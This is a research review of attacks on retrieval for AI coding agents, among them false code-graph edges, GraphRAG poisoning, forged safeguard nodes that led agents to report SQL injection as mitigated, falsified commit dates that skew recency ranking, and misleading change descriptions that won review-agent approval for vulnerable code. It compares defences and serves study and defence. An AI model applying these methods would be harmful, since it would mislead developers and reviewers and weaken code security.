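The nodes that a false edge adds don't all reach the model, because the algorithm keeps only the best-scoring candidates. Suppose it keeps 20, and the neighbourhood without the false edge contains 12 useful nodes and 48 useless ones. If the scoring wrongly ranks 5% of useless nodes above the useful ones, about two of the 48 rank first, and all 12 useful nodes still fit. The false edge raises the number of useless candidates to 249: the original 48, the module and its 200 neighbours. At the same error rate, about 12 of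 them rank first, leaving eight places for the useful nodes, so recall drops from 100% to 67%.

If the utility module gets into the context, the next round of search may use it as a starting node, and its 200 neighbours are then only one hop away.

A short program listing elsewhere in the paper describes a different search. It expands the graph, measures confidence and returns the whole neighbourhood without filtering for the best candidates, so all 200 neighbours could reach the model. The damage from a false edge therefore depends heavily on which version Chronos runs.

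The extra candidates also take time to score. If each node has ten edges, a search from one file reaches up to about 1,000 nodes at the third hop. A false edge from that file to the utility module can add as many as 2,000 more at that hop, because each of the module's 200 neighbours has about ten neighbours.

### Stopping too early

A false edge can also end the search before it finds the cause of the bug. Kodezi defines confidence as

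confidence = 1 − H(C|q)/H_max

where H(C|q) is the uncertainty that remains about the context C given the query q, and H_max is the largest value it can take. If H_max is 5 bits, the search reaches 90% confidence once the remaining uncertainty falls to 0.5 bits. The formula doesn't measure whether the context is correct, and a clear but false explanation could reduce uncertainty just as well as a true one.

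In one of Kodezi's case studies, an application crashed after a change to its login code. Confidence was 32% after one hop, 67% after two and 91% after three, when the search had found the relevant tests and stopped. If a planted node had raised confidence above 90% at the second hop, the search would have stopped before reaching those tests.

Kodezi's researchers recognise the problem in FLARE, a rival method that retrieves more text when the model seems unsure, objecting that models can be "confidently wrong about bug fixes". They also offer a proof that Chronos's search almost always reaches its threshold, but the proof assumes that the search keeps adding relevant nodes. An attacker's nodes break that assumption, and the search can reach the threshold without finding the bug.

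### Poisoning graphs built from text

The best measurements of false links come from systems that answer questions about ordinary text, not code. In Microsoft's GraphRAG, a language model reads a collection of documents and builds a graph of entities and their relations. The system then searches this graph to answer questions.

*GraphRAG under Fire* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares two attacks on GraphRAG. The older attack, PoisonedRAG, plants passages that pair an expected question with a wrong answer. The paper's own attack, GragPoison, plants false relations. The table shows how often the systems gave a wrong answer.

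| Questions | PoisonedRAG on ordinary text retrieval | PoisonedRAG on GraphRAG | GragPoison on GraphRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 88.4% | 57.6% | 89.2% |
| Geography | 71.6% | 59.3% | 76.1% |
| Medicine | 69.5% | 58.9% | 75.8% |
| Cyber-security | 97.4% | 68.4% | 96.4% |

The rates count every wrong answer, so they may include questions the systems would have got wrong without an attack. The differences between columns are more informative. They give some support to Kodezi's claim that a graph provides natural protection, since the older attack did worse on GraphRAG in all four subjects. But the advantage disappeared when the attackers targeted the graph.

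Liang and colleagues give two reasons for the older attack's weakness. The language model that builds the graph may leave out a planted claim, particularly when the claim appears alongside accurate text. GraphRAG also favours relations between well-connected entities, and a newly invented entity has few connections.

GragPoison gets around this by adding supporting relations. For example, an attacker who wants false answers about how a piece of malware works plants a claim that it has switched to a new technique, then several more claims that link that technique to other entities. Going from no supporting relations to three raised the success rate by 40% to 60%, but increasing them from five to ten added only about 1%. Each planted relation affected two or three questions on average. Answers to other questions stayed the same, so a general quality check might not reveal the attack.

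Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *KEPo*, give a similar account of why isolated text fails and propose another way to connect it. Their attack uses an invented history that starts from a true fact and ends with a false claim, which has the latest date. They argue that this history has lower perplexity for a language model than a false claim on its own. Perplexity here is p^(−1/n), where p is the probability the model gives to the planted text after reading the true fact, and n is the text's length in tokens.

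Some of the predicted improvement comes from the length of the text alone. A four-token claim with a probability of 10⁻⁸ scores 100, while an eight-token history with the same total probability scores only 10. By this argument, a longer story would do better even if the model assigned it the same total probability as a shorter one.

Attacking a code graph this way is usually harder. A parser, not a language model, normally extracts imports and calls, so writing a false sentence doesn't create a false import. However, Kodezi says Chronos's graph also includes edges from review comments and files that changed in the same commit. An outsider may be able to influence those edges without access to the graph database.

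### False facts in a code graph

In *Oracle Poisoning*, Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues (2026) tested false entries in a real code graph of about 42 million nodes. Agents queried it in everyday use through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. The tools shared a database login without individual permissions, so any authenticated session could change the graph as well as read it. Write access to an index may therefore be easier to get than it sounds.

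The researchers tried six scenarios, five of which added 19 nodes in total. In one, they added a chain of three function records: a request handler, a function that cleans user input, and a database call. The cleaning function didn't exist in the code. Before the change, an agent correctly said it couldn't confirm any input cleaning. Afterwards, it concluded that the risk of SQL injection "appears to be mitigated".

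Another scenario combined the two meanings of dependency confusion. The researchers added a package record with version 99.0.1 and a link to an attacker-controlled repository. The agent reported 99.0.1 as the latest version. Birsan's attack uses the same trick to fool an installer, but here the package registry could be clean.

In the main experiment, nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were each asked in 30 runs whether SQL injection was mitigated. They accepted the false safeguard in 269 of the 270 runs, and the remaining run timed out. The package scenario succeeded in all 270 runs.

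In these runs, the tool returned the same false records whatever the agent asked for, instead of searching the 42-million-node graph, so the planted data always reached the model. The researchers therefore fixed *r* at 1 in the earlier formula for attack success, *r* × *g*, and measured only *g*. They repeated the test with a live database and got nearly the same results, but that doesn't show how often an agent would find three false nodes among 42 million.

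The count also includes six answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 that accepted the claim with caveats. Excluding them leaves 263 acceptances out of 269. The agents had no other tool for checking the code, and the researchers didn't test whether human reviewers would have believed the same records. All nine models now have successors, so current rates may differ.

One model, GPT-5.1, accepted the false claim every time a tool returned the records, but never when the researchers pasted them into the question. Several of the code-poisoning studies put planted code directly in the prompt, so they could underestimate the risk for some agents.

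### What the question and the forgery changed

The near-total acceptance was in response to a yes-or-no question. When the researchers instead asked three of the models to analyse the function's security, acceptance fell to 3.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 6.9% for GPT-5-mini and 55.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models hedged more, but that doesn't show that they detected the forgery. A developer could still waste time on a report that treats an invented safeguard as one of several possibilities.

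Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues say that agents ask yes-or-no questions most often, but they cite no usage data. An agent repairing a bug probably asks both yes-or-no questions, such as "does this function call that one?", and open-ended ones, such as "what could cause this error?". The experiment didn't measure which files were chosen or whether repairs succeeded, so its percentages can't replace Kodezi's 27.8%.

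Three models also accepted more forged records when the forgeries were more convincing. They rejected every record with an obviously suspicious name. They accepted 15% to 32% of records with believable names but other warning signs, such as the wrong file extension, and all records that followed the project's naming conventions and referred to a known security standard.

Models were much better at rejecting code that was itself dangerous than at rejecting false claims about a safeguard, which contain no bad code to recognise. When the graph presented insecure patterns as established practice, three models each accepted them in 0% to 20% of ten runs. The older and smaller models in CodePoisonRAG reproduced planted weaknesses far more often, but there the planted functions looked like solutions to the task.

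In the sixth scenario, the researchers added no nodes but changed the record of a real function to say that it used safe database queries, met a security standard and had passed review by the security team. Three models accepted the claims in all 89 valid runs. A safeguard that appears between two snapshots looks like a normal repair, and the models accepted the claims in 88 of 89 runs when they could also see an older record without those properties.

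This test was easier than it sounds, since one version asked whether the problem had been fixed "based on these properties", which made yes almost the only sensible answer. The result still shows that a record of past versions doesn't help much when the false change is believable.

### Which defences helped?

Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues tried several defences, some of them only against invented nodes.

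| Defence | Against invented nodes | Against altered properties |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access for the agent's tools | Blocks changes made through those tools | Blocks changes made through those tools |
| An earlier snapshot of the graph | Agents flagged the new node as suspicious | Models accepted the change in 97% to 100% of runs |
| A second tool that searches the source code | Acceptance fell from 100% to between 0% and 25% | Not tested |
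| A follow-up prompt that names the suspect node | Models reconsidered in 97% to 100% of runs | Not tested |
| A follow-up prompt to be generally sceptical | Models doubted false and genuine data equally often | Not tested |

Stronger standing instructions had no effect. The models acknowledged that they should verify what their tools returned, then accepted the false records anyway. General scepticism also failed. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, questioned both the false and the genuine data every time.

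Naming the suspect node worked well, but someone who already knows which node to suspect has little need to ask the model. The result may also be inflated because the tool always returned the same answer, and a model prompted to reconsider could detect the repetition.

Source-code search is more promising because it doesn't require advance knowledge of the attack. When the search did not find the invented function, the model in most runs either rejected the graph data or pointed out the contradiction. The evidence is thin, though, because each of the three models had only ten runs and the search always returned an unambiguous "not found".

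In another trial, the researchers gave an agent a weaker contradiction. The project's task records contained no sign of the supposed safeguard, and the agent explained that "not all code changes are tracked in work items". This was reasonable because task records are often incomplete, whereas a function missing from the source code is much harder to explain away.

### Three tests for graph validation

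Graph validation, the mitigation that Kodezi lists for fake dependencies, can automate this comparison. In its simplest form, it rebuilds the graph from the source code and checks the stored graph against it.

| False or misleading entry | Would a rebuild catch it? |
|---|---|
| An edge with no code behind it | Yes, if the rebuild can find all genuine edges |
| A false property on a real function | Only if the property can be worked out from the code |
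| A real import that serves no purpose | No |

The comparison has to cover the whole graph, because the attack on the cleaning function needed only three of the 42 million nodes. A random check of 1% of nodes would have about a 3% chance of including at least one of those three.

Kodezi says that Chronos updates its index when files change and rebuilds it fully once a week. If an attacker adds an edge to the stored graph and nobody edits the files it connects, the edge could survive for up to a week, until the next full rebuild. That rebuild removes the edge only if it replaces the old graph instead of merging with it. If the attacker controls the program that builds the graph, rebuilding will reproduce the false edge, so the check needs an independent copy of the program.

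Only some of the claims in the altered function record can be checked against the code. A program can examine the code to see whether a database query handles user input safely, at least in simple cases. To check whether the security team reviewed the function in March, the validator needs the code-hosting platform's review records. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues suggest checking whether each change to a security property has a matching commit, pull request or task, but they haven't tested this.

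A pointless import is the hardest case because the dependency is real. Suppose an attacker gets a maintainer to accept a small change that imports the utility module with 200 neighbours. Any accurate rebuild of the graph will include that import. A tool that flags unused imports would catch the crudest version, but the attacker could get past it by adding one harmless call to the module. Graph validation can confirm that an edge exists, but not that following it will help retrieval.

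Giving less weight to edges that lead to highly connected modules would weaken the attack, but it would also hide genuine causes, since many bugs come from shared settings or common utilities. GraphRAG instead favours well-connected entities, which is why supporting relations helped GragPoison.

Another option is to limit how many results can come through one edge. In the earlier example, with 20 places, a limit of three would leave about five useless nodes in the results, two from the honest neighbourhood and three through the false edge. The other 15 places would be enough for all 12 useful nodes. But if five useful nodes were behind a single honest edge, the limit would drop two of them. There seems to be no published test of such a limit for code graphs.

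### Why are honest edges hard to prove?

Checking an edge against the source code works best when dependencies are explicit in the code. In Java, an import usually names a class, and a graph builder can find the file that defines it, as the compiler does.

Python is less predictable, partly because a program can assemble a module's name as text while it runs, then import whatever has that name. Django loads many of its components this way at start-up, using names listed in a project's settings file, so a component can be a real dependency even though no import statement names it. Method calls can also be hard to trace. A line that calls `save()` could run code from any of a dozen classes, depending on the kind of object it receives.

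A validator therefore needs a rule for edges it can't prove. Suppose a graph contains 1,000 genuine but unprovable edges and an attacker adds five false ones. Deleting every unproven edge removes all five but also removes the 1,000 genuine ones. Keeping them all lets the attack through. Sending them to a person for review produces 1,005 alerts, of which only about 0.5% point to a false edge.

Running the program's tests and recording which functions call each other would confirm some of the 1,000 edges. It couldn't disprove the rest, because an edge may matter only in cases no test covers. A retriever could instead label each edge with the evidence for it and give unproven edges less weight. An attacker who disguised a false edge as a dynamic import would then gain less from it, but real dynamic imports would also become harder to find.

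Ambiguous links cause failures even without an attacker. Kodezi describes a large TypeScript project with dynamic imports, in which several packages exported interfaces with the same name. Chronos retrieved all the relevant files but imported the interface from the wrong package, which created a circular dependency. The paper's abstract reports a 41.2% success rate on "dynamic language issues". A later table gives the same figure for bugs that span more than one programming language, so it isn't clear which category the figure describes.

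### Access controls and signed updates

Preventing false entries is easier than recognising them afterwards. An agent that only looks things up doesn't need permission to change the graph. Giving its tools a read-only login blocks the route used in *Oracle Poisoning*, whichever model the agent runs on. This usually takes a single configuration change, and Neo4j, the database in that study, supports read-only roles.

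That leaves the administrators, the program that builds the graph, and everyone who can change the source code. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues also assessed four other code-analysis platforms from their public documentation. They concluded that someone with access to a project's build system could upload a false index to Sourcegraph, a code search platform, and that its assistant Cody would treat the index as authoritative, but they didn't test this on a live system. Giving Cody read-only access wouldn't prevent the attack, because the false data would arrive through the normal update process.

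Logs can help catch false entries added through the routes that remain open. A graph normally changes in batches when the indexer runs, so a single node that appears during an interactive session deserves attention. But someone has to read the log, and agents may use the false entry before then.

Signed updates would go further. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues propose, but haven't tested, a scheme in which each entry would carry a cryptographic signature linking it to the commit or indexing run that produced it. If somebody altered a function's properties directly in the database, the signature would no longer match. Code graphs would then have the kind of record that *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* finds missing for installed packages.

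The retriever would also need to check that each signature refers to the current version of the code. Otherwise an attacker could restore an old edge that is no longer accurate but still has a valid signature.

Signatures are also only as reliable as the people who hold the keys. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* gives the example of xz-utils, a widely used compression package that was backdoored in 2024. Its packages were signed, but the attacker had used social engineering against the key holder. An attacker who adds a pointless import doesn't need to go that far, because once a maintainer accepts the import, the indexer will sign the resulting edge like any other.

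## How can commit history mislead retrieval, and can its dates be verified?

Recency weighting favours newer code, which should keep outdated code away from the model, but it works only if the dates are right. Most projects keep their history in Git, which accepts whatever dates the person making a commit supplies. Kodezi's temporal attack, which manipulated these dates, succeeded only 11.2% of the time. But a single false date could overturn many rankings, on one reading of Kodezi's scoring formula.

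### What a commit records

A commit records the changed files, a message and its parents, which are the commits it builds on. Most commits have one parent, but a merge, which joins separate lines of work, has at least two. A commit also has two dates. Flint, Chauhan and Dyer (2021) explain in *Escaping the Time Pit* that the author date records when somebody originally made the change, and the committer date when somebody last modified the commit. The two usually match, but rebasing, which moves commits to a new place in the history, changes the committer date.

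A Git commit's author date and committer date normally come from the clock of the computer that makes the commit. Git lets the user set either date to something else, and no server has to confirm it.

*SWE-Time* (2026), a test of how well models understand a repository's past, expresses the state of a repository after an ordinary commit *c* as

S_c = Apply(S_par(c), δ_c)

where par(*c*) is the parent commit and δ_c is the set of changes that *c* makes. The formula contains no dates. Parents and changes are enough to reconstruct every version, so a wrong date breaks nothing and can go unnoticed for years.

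A commit's parent links are harder to fake than its dates because Git identifies each commit by a hash of its contents, its dates and its parents' hashes. Changing the date of an old commit gives that commit and all its descendants new hashes, and anyone with an earlier copy of the repository can see that the histories no longer match. But a new commit can carry a false date without changing the hashes of earlier commits.

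### How often are real dates wrong?

Flint and colleagues searched 23.2 million commits from 282,781 GitHub repositories for impossible dates. They found 4,735 commits (0.02%) dated before November 1990, when CVS, a version control system much older than Git, was first released. Nearly all of these had a timestamp of zero, which computers display as 1 January 1970. Another 11 commits were dated 2025, 2027 or 2037, although the data came from about 2015.

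A further 18,762 commits, or about 0.08%, were dated earlier than at least one of their parents. The researchers examined 20 of these and found that 17 were out of order by less than a day, probably because of wrong clocks or time zones. Another was out of order by almost 19 days.

Ordinary tools caused many of the date errors. The researchers could check the messages of 3,122 impossibly old commits, and 91% contained the tag of git-svn, a program that connects Git to an older version control system. Of 239 research papers that used dates from software projects, 149 described no step to clean or filter them.

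These counts cover only impossible dates. If a developer makes a commit today on top of a parent from March and dates it to June, the new commit passes both tests. Nobody knows how many dates are plausible but false.

### What is a false date worth to Chronos?

Chronos keeps a memory of code, past bugs and their fixes. Kodezi's paper gives this formula for ranking what the memory returns:

score = 0.4 × semantic + 0.3 × temporal + 0.2 × structural + 0.1 × pattern

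The semantic signal is based on similarity in meaning, the structural signal on links in the code graph, and the pattern signal on matches with known error messages. The temporal signal is e^(−0.1*t*), where *t* is the item's age in a unit Kodezi doesn't give.

If *t* is in days, an item from today has a temporal signal of 1, which adds 0.3 to its score. An item from 30 days ago has a signal of e^(−3), or 0.05, which adds 0.015. Changing the older item's date to today therefore raises its score by 0.285, as much as increasing its semantic similarity by 0.71 would.

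Chronos's similarity search drops anything below 0.75, so few items differ that much in similarity. Among the items that pass, the semantic part of the score ranges only from 0.30 to 0.40. An age difference of just over four days is enough to outweigh that entire range.

The other two signals can still protect a useful item, as the following invented example shows.

| Item | Semantic | Temporal | Structural | Pattern | Score |
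|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful fix, 30 days old | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.545 |
| Irrelevant fix, 30 days old | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.395 |
| The same irrelevant fix, redated to today | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.680 |

The false date moves the irrelevant fix from well behind the useful one to well ahead of it. The useful fix would stay ahead only with nearly perfect structural and pattern signals, and would score 0.695 if both were 1.

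All of this depends on the unit of *t*. The next table shows the effect of changing a 30-day-old item's date to today.

| Unit of *t* | Temporal signal after 30 days | Gain in score | Equivalent gain in similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours | Almost 0 | 0.300 | 0.75 |
| Days | 0.05 | 0.285 | 0.71 |
| Weeks | 0.65 | 0.105 | 0.26 |
| Months | 0.90 | 0.029 | 0.07 |

Kodezi's benchmark gives a reason to doubt that the unit is days, because it spreads the clues to each bug over three to twelve months of history. With *t* in days, a three-month-old commit has a temporal signal of about 0.0001, so the formula would treat it almost the same as a year-old commit and give any irrelevant commit from today a lead of 0.3. Months would suit the benchmark better. If *t* is in months, a false date would matter little, which would also help explain the temporal attack's low success rate.

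But the paper also describes a different ranking for the same memory, in which Chronos multiplies a bug's recency by how often its pattern occurs and how successful past fixes were. If recency decays at the same daily rate, redating a 30-day-old item to today multiplies its score by about 20. A more relevant item that is 30 days old would need a combined advantage of about twentyfold in the other two factors to match it.

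Future dates could do even more damage. If an item's date is 30 days ahead, *t* is −30 and the temporal signal is e^3, or about 20. The item gets about 6 points from its date alone, while a correctly dated item can score at most 1 in total. One line of code that treats negative ages as zero would prevent this, but the paper doesn't mention such a check. Without it, the stray future dates that Flint and colleagues found could inflate scores in the same way by accident.

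### Why the ablation doesn't limit the damage

Kodezi ran two date-related ablations on Chronos, which are tests that remove part of a system to see how much it contributes. Removing time-based weights from the graph search lowered debugging success by 4.8 percentage points. Making the memory ignore the age of its items, which comes closer to removing the temporal signal from the scoring formula, lowered it by 3.4 points. These results don't show that an attacker who manipulates dates could reduce success by at most about five points, because the tests removed the use of dates rather than supplying false ones.

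That conclusion would be wrong, because an ablation removes the temporal signal from every item, whereas an attacker changes it for chosen items. In the example above, the useful fix still leads by 0.53 to 0.38 when age is ignored, but a single false date puts it behind by 0.135.

The ablation figures are also averages over many ordinary bugs. If the outcome depended on dates for only one bug in twenty, removing them would lower the average by at most five percentage points, but an attacker who picked those bugs could make the agent fail on all of them.

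### Who needs a false date?

New code that an attacker plants gets the full benefit of recency weighting with its true date, so the attacker doesn't need to falsify the date. A false date is useful for making old material look new, or new material look old.

Backdating a change can hide the cause of a bug. In one of Kodezi's examples, an application crashes while processing refunds because a two-day-old change to a settings file cut a time limit from 30 seconds to five. Chronos finds the change partly because it is recent. With *t* in days, the change's age adds 0.25 to its score. If its author had backdated it by two months, its age would add less than 0.001.

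Backdating might even remove a commit from the search. Kodezi says Chronos keeps code versions from the last 1,000 commits or two years. If it measures the two years by the commit's own date, it could discard a new commit backdated by three years. Even without false dates, a large number of trivial commits could push useful history past the 1,000-commit limit and out of the memory.

An attacker who makes old code look new could cause the agent to retrieve an abandoned interface or an insecure version of a function that has since been fixed. The harm then depends on what the model does with the outdated code.

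### Does old code mislead a model?

The best evidence comes from a test by Weng and colleagues of 17 functions that had changed. When given only a function's old version, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and GPT-4.1 mini usually copied the outdated call. Adding the current version prevented most of these errors.

The old versions were only one commit behind the current ones, so code doesn't have to be very old to cause errors. Whether recency weighting could separate two such versions depends on how the index dates a function. If it uses the date of the snapshot, the versions may be minutes apart and score almost the same, but if it uses the date somebody last edited the function, they may be years apart.

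The two models also tended to fail on the same functions. Of the 13 that misled GPT-4.1 mini, 12 also misled Qwen. An attacker might therefore not need to know which model the victim uses, although 17 functions are too few to be sure. By contrast, the blocker documents that Shafran and colleagues tested rarely worked on a model other than the one they targeted.

Weng and colleagues kept only functions that Qwen could call correctly when it saw the current code, which slightly exaggerated the effect on Qwen. Qwen followed the old version of 15 of the 19 functions before this selection, or 79%, compared with 88% after it.

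The study shows that old code misleads models, but it doesn't show that false dates do. The researchers chose which version each model saw, so no retriever ranked anything by date. They also hid all information about the code's age. In a preliminary run, the labels on the snippets hinted at which version was current, so the researchers replaced them and repeated the experiment. A retriever that shows dates to the model might help it choose the current version, but a false date might make it more confident in the wrong one. Neither possibility has been tested yet.

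### Can a description mislead as well as a date?

Commit messages and descriptions of proposed changes are as easy to falsify as dates, and there is better evidence of their effect. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on reviewing code for vulnerabilities. The models received 247 vulnerable files and 250 repaired ones, with requests that varied in what they claimed about the code.

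When the request included a firm statement that the code had no vulnerabilities, every model reported fewer of the vulnerable files. GPT-4o-mini's rate fell from 97.2% to 3.6%. Claude Opus 4.5's rate fell least, from 95.7% to 88.8%, and the other four models' rates fell by between 16 and 60 percentage points.

The high starting rates are less impressive because most of the models also reported vulnerabilities in nearly all the repaired files, though some of those alerts pointed to real but unrelated bugs. Opus 4.5 flagged 88% of the repaired files when the request was neutral and 71% when it was reassuring. The gap between its rates for vulnerable and repaired files widened from about 8 points to 18. The false claim seems to have made Opus, at least, less likely to report problems in general, rather than worse at telling vulnerable files from repaired ones.

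The researchers also tested two review tools, Claude Code and CodeRabbit, on changes that put 33 known vulnerabilities back into real projects. With a bare description, the tools rejected 29 of the changes. Crude claims that a change was safe made almost no difference and sometimes aroused suspicion. More carefully tailored descriptions eventually won approval for 32 of the 33. But on repeated reviews of the same changes, Claude Code approved them again only 76% of the time and CodeRabbit 66%.

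Removing the text largely undid the effect. Claude Code rejected 12 of its 17 changes once the researchers removed the description, and four of the other five once they also removed the commit message and comments. The remaining change had passed even with a bare description.

This evidence concerns descriptions in code review, not dates in retrieval, but it suggests that a false commit message could also influence an agent that searches history. The remedy would be harder to apply there because an agent like Wang and colleagues' uses commit messages to find earlier fixes, whereas a reviewer can judge a change without its description. An agent could search by message and then hide the message from the model, so that the false text could still affect the ranking but not how the model judges the code.

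### Which false dates can a check catch?

Kodezi lists "timestamp verify" as its mitigation for temporal attacks but doesn't explain what Chronos verifies. Several checks could fit that name, and they detect different problems.

| Check | New commit with an old date | Old code resubmitted as new | Old code after an honest, trivial edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look for impossible dates | Only if it is older than a parent | No | No |
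| Use the time the server received it | Yes | Only if the server dates the code itself | No |
| Require signed commits | No | No | No |
| Keep a log of repository states | Yes, by its place in the log | Shows any rewriting of history | No |
| Compare with the current version | No | Only if the current code differs | No |

A program can easily flag commits dated before a parent or in the future. False alarms should be rare in most projects. Flint and colleagues' first search found out-of-order commits in fewer than 2% of repositories, where they made up 0.55% of commits. Ignoring differences of less than a day would remove most of these alarms, and falsifying a date by one day changes Chronos's score by only 0.03 when *t* is in days. But an attacker can choose an old parent, which leaves months of plausible dates between the parent and the present.

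A code-hosting platform can use its own clock to record when each commit arrives. Ranking commits by that time makes a false date in the commit irrelevant. The platform's record would also show when a patch reached a copied project. *Estimating Patch Propagation Times across (Blockchain) Forks* (2022) reports that such projects typically take over patches from the original by rebasing, so their commit history doesn't reliably show when a patch arrived.

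When a project moves to a new platform, its entire history gets the same receipt date. Receipt times also aren't stored in the Git repository, so an agent working from a local copy can't see them unless the platform supplies them separately.

More seriously, receipt times can help an attacker who resubmits old material. Changing a commit's date creates a new commit with a new hash, which the server correctly records as arriving today. To prevent this, the server has to record when it first received each version of a function, not just each commit. Code first received in 2019 then keeps that date however often someone resubmits it unchanged.

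A developer can sign a commit with a private cryptographic key. The signature covers the commit's dates, message and parents, so changing any of them later invalidates it. But it doesn't prove that the dates were true when the developer signed, because someone can set a computer's clock back a year and still produce a valid signature. The signature also identifies the key that signed the commit, which helps later investigations and supports limits on how many retrieval results one contributor can supply.

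A Git branch is a name that points to a commit, and signing commits does not sign that pointer. Someone who controls the server can move it back to an older commit, and an agent that downloads the branch then gets outdated code with valid signatures. In 2016, Santiago Torres-Arias and colleagues proposed addressing this with a signed, append-only log that records where each branch points after every update. A later project, gittuf, builds on this idea and adds rules about who may change which parts of a repository.

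Such a log gives the retriever an order of events that doesn't depend on anyone's clock. If entry 500 introduced a commit, the commit entered the branch after everything in entry 499, regardless of its date. The retriever could measure age in log entries instead of days. The log would still record whatever trusted developers accepted, including pointless changes.

The most direct protection against outdated code is to compare it with the current version, which doesn't require dates. Before passing a chunk to the model, the retriever checks whether the same text still exists in the version the agent is working on. If not, it drops the chunk or labels it as historical. This would have caught all 17 old functions in Weng and colleagues' study, since each had changed. It would also catch outdated chunks in an index that hasn't been updated to match the repository.

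Weng and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, related measures such as labelling each snippet with its commit or indexing time, and checking that the search has found current code before the model starts writing. Dropping every old chunk would throw away the earlier fixes that make history useful, so labelling is probably better for an agent that searches past commits. The comparison also can't recognise outdated code that the project still contains, such as an old interface kept for existing customers.

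### The honest edit

None of these checks stops someone from making old code look recent by editing it. Suppose a project still contains a deprecated 40-line function, last changed 30 days ago. A contributor corrects a spelling mistake in one of its comments, and a maintainer accepts the change. The commit's date is true, the signature is valid, the log is complete and the function matches the current version. If Chronos dates a function by its last edit, and *t* is in days, the correction raises the function's score by the same 0.285 as a false date would.

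The edit can also mislead an agent that doesn't use dates. HAFixAgent looks up the commit that last changed the faulty lines, so if a later commit changes only their spacing, the agent finds that commit instead of the one that introduced the fault.

Commit dates can also mislead retrieval without an attacker. When a team runs an automatic formatter over a whole project, every file it changes gets the same recent date, so recency no longer shows which of those files had meaningful changes.

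One possible defence is to ignore edits that don't affect how the program behaves, such as changes to comments and spacing. Comparing the parsed code before and after an edit can detect these. The attacker could respond by renaming a variable or adding a harmless line, which changes the parsed code but not what the function does.

Another defence is to average the temporal signal over all lines. In the 40-line function, one line would have a signal of 1 and the other 39 a signal of 0.05, for an average of about 0.07. The edit would then add less than 0.01 to the score instead of 0.285. But averaging would also discount small mistakes, which cause many bugs. The change that caused the refund crash in Kodezi's example may have affected just one line. In a 40-line settings file whose other lines were a month old, averaging would cut the contribution of its age from 0.25 to 0.02.

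It may be simpler to rely less on recency. By Kodezi's own figures, Chronos loses only 3.4 percentage points when its memory ignores age, and dates then can't affect that part of the ranking. A retriever could also use recency only when the bug report suggests a recent cause, such as a failure that began after last week's release. That would keep most of the benefit for bugs like the refund crash, but it would let whoever writes the bug report control when dates count, and on a public project that may be the attacker.

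## Are agents that search the code themselves less exposed?

Kodezi's three attacks target a system that ranks stored code with fixed formulas. Many coding agents now search the live files instead and choose each query after reading the results of the last one. An attacker has no index to tamper with in these agents, but they still read whatever the repository contains.

### How do current agents find code?

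The simplest method is text search. A program such as `grep` lists every line that contains a given word or pattern, and the agent opens the files that look promising. The model does the filtering that a ranking formula would otherwise do. *How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?* (2026) describes text search as the predominant design among commercial assistants.

Claude Code searches and reads files on the developer's machine and needs no index, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works in large codebases* (14 May 2026). OpenAI's Codex seems to do the same. *Chapter 5* of an undated, unofficial guide to both tools' source code describes Codex running the search program ripgrep from the command line.

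Cursor and GitHub Copilot combine text search with a semantic index, which stores embeddings of the code in advance. Cursor's *Semantic & agentic search* describes this combination and is undated, but Tech Dev Notes (2026) carried the same description on 26 June. Cursor's agent uses text search for exact names and the index for concepts. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent works faster with semantic code search* (2026) announced a similar combination for Copilot's coding agent on 17 March, and GitHub's documentation still described it in September.

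None of these companies describes a stored code graph like the one in Chronos. The nearest equivalent is a language server, a program that analyzes source code to find where each function is defined and used. Teams can add one to Claude Code, and Visual Studio Code's *How Copilot understands your workspace*, also undated, lists a similar tool for Copilot.

The benefit of adding an index is uncertain. Two companies have tested it on their own products. Cursor claims 12.5% higher accuracy on questions about code than with text search alone, while GitHub found that its agent finished tasks 2% faster with no change in quality.

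### Stuffing a text search

A plain text search doesn't rank its results, so planted code only has to contain the words the agent searches for. An attacker can copy those words from a public bug report. Visual Studio Code warns that every match from a Copilot search enters the conversation, even if the agent never opens the file. Anthropic says that searching for a common function name in a large code base can return thousands of matches, and that Claude uses up context opening files to find the right one.

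The agent can respond by changing its query. In one *ContextBench* task, an agent called Agentless selected ten files for a Django bug, five from the directory for database models, but missed the file that produces E028, the error in the bug report. A text search for "E028" should lead to that file and wouldn't match lookalikes that only repeat the word "models". An attacker who had read the bug report could add "E028" to the planted code, but the agent could then open the matching files and see which one raises the error.

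A language server filters more strictly, because it returns only references to one particular function and ignores others with the same name, including lookalikes. A planted call to the real function would still appear, since it is a genuine reference.

Developers can also exclude files that produce many useless matches, such as generated code. But some of these settings are stored in the repository, so someone who can change them could hide useful code instead of adding useless code. When a text search finds nothing, Copilot's agent gets a hint that files may be excluded, but a flood of other matches would prevent that hint.

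Another precaution is to keep large volumes of search results out of the main conversation. Cursor can send a separate agent to search in its own context window and return only the relevant findings. The main agent then depends on the other agent's judgement. Some systems instead write the results to a file, which the agent can search or read in part. Sen, Kasturi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Is Grep All You Need?* with 116 questions about long chat histories. Codex with GPT-5.4 answered 93.1% correctly when text-search results appeared directly in the conversation, but 55.2% when it had to read them from a file.

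Sen and colleagues also added unrelated conversations to the material being searched. On average, accuracy barely fell with either text search or embeddings. This is weak evidence about stuffing, because the added conversations weren't written to resemble the answers. The paper also gives conflicting figures for Claude Code with Opus 4.6 using text search over the full history, 76.7% in one table and 94.0% in another, so the study can't show which method is less affected by the added material.

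Agents may have trouble recovering if the first files they see are irrelevant. In a pilot with 45 coding tasks, Qin and Xie gave agents some files before letting them search. Agents given random irrelevant files explored more and identified the right files less accurately than those given ordinary search results. *Context Has a Price* found only a small increase in searching after random code, so the size of this effect is unclear.

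### False links in live code

An agent that doesn't use a stored graph can't be misled by the graph's false edges. The invented safeguard that fooled nine models in *Oracle Poisoning* existed only in a graph database, so an agent that searched the source code would not have found it.

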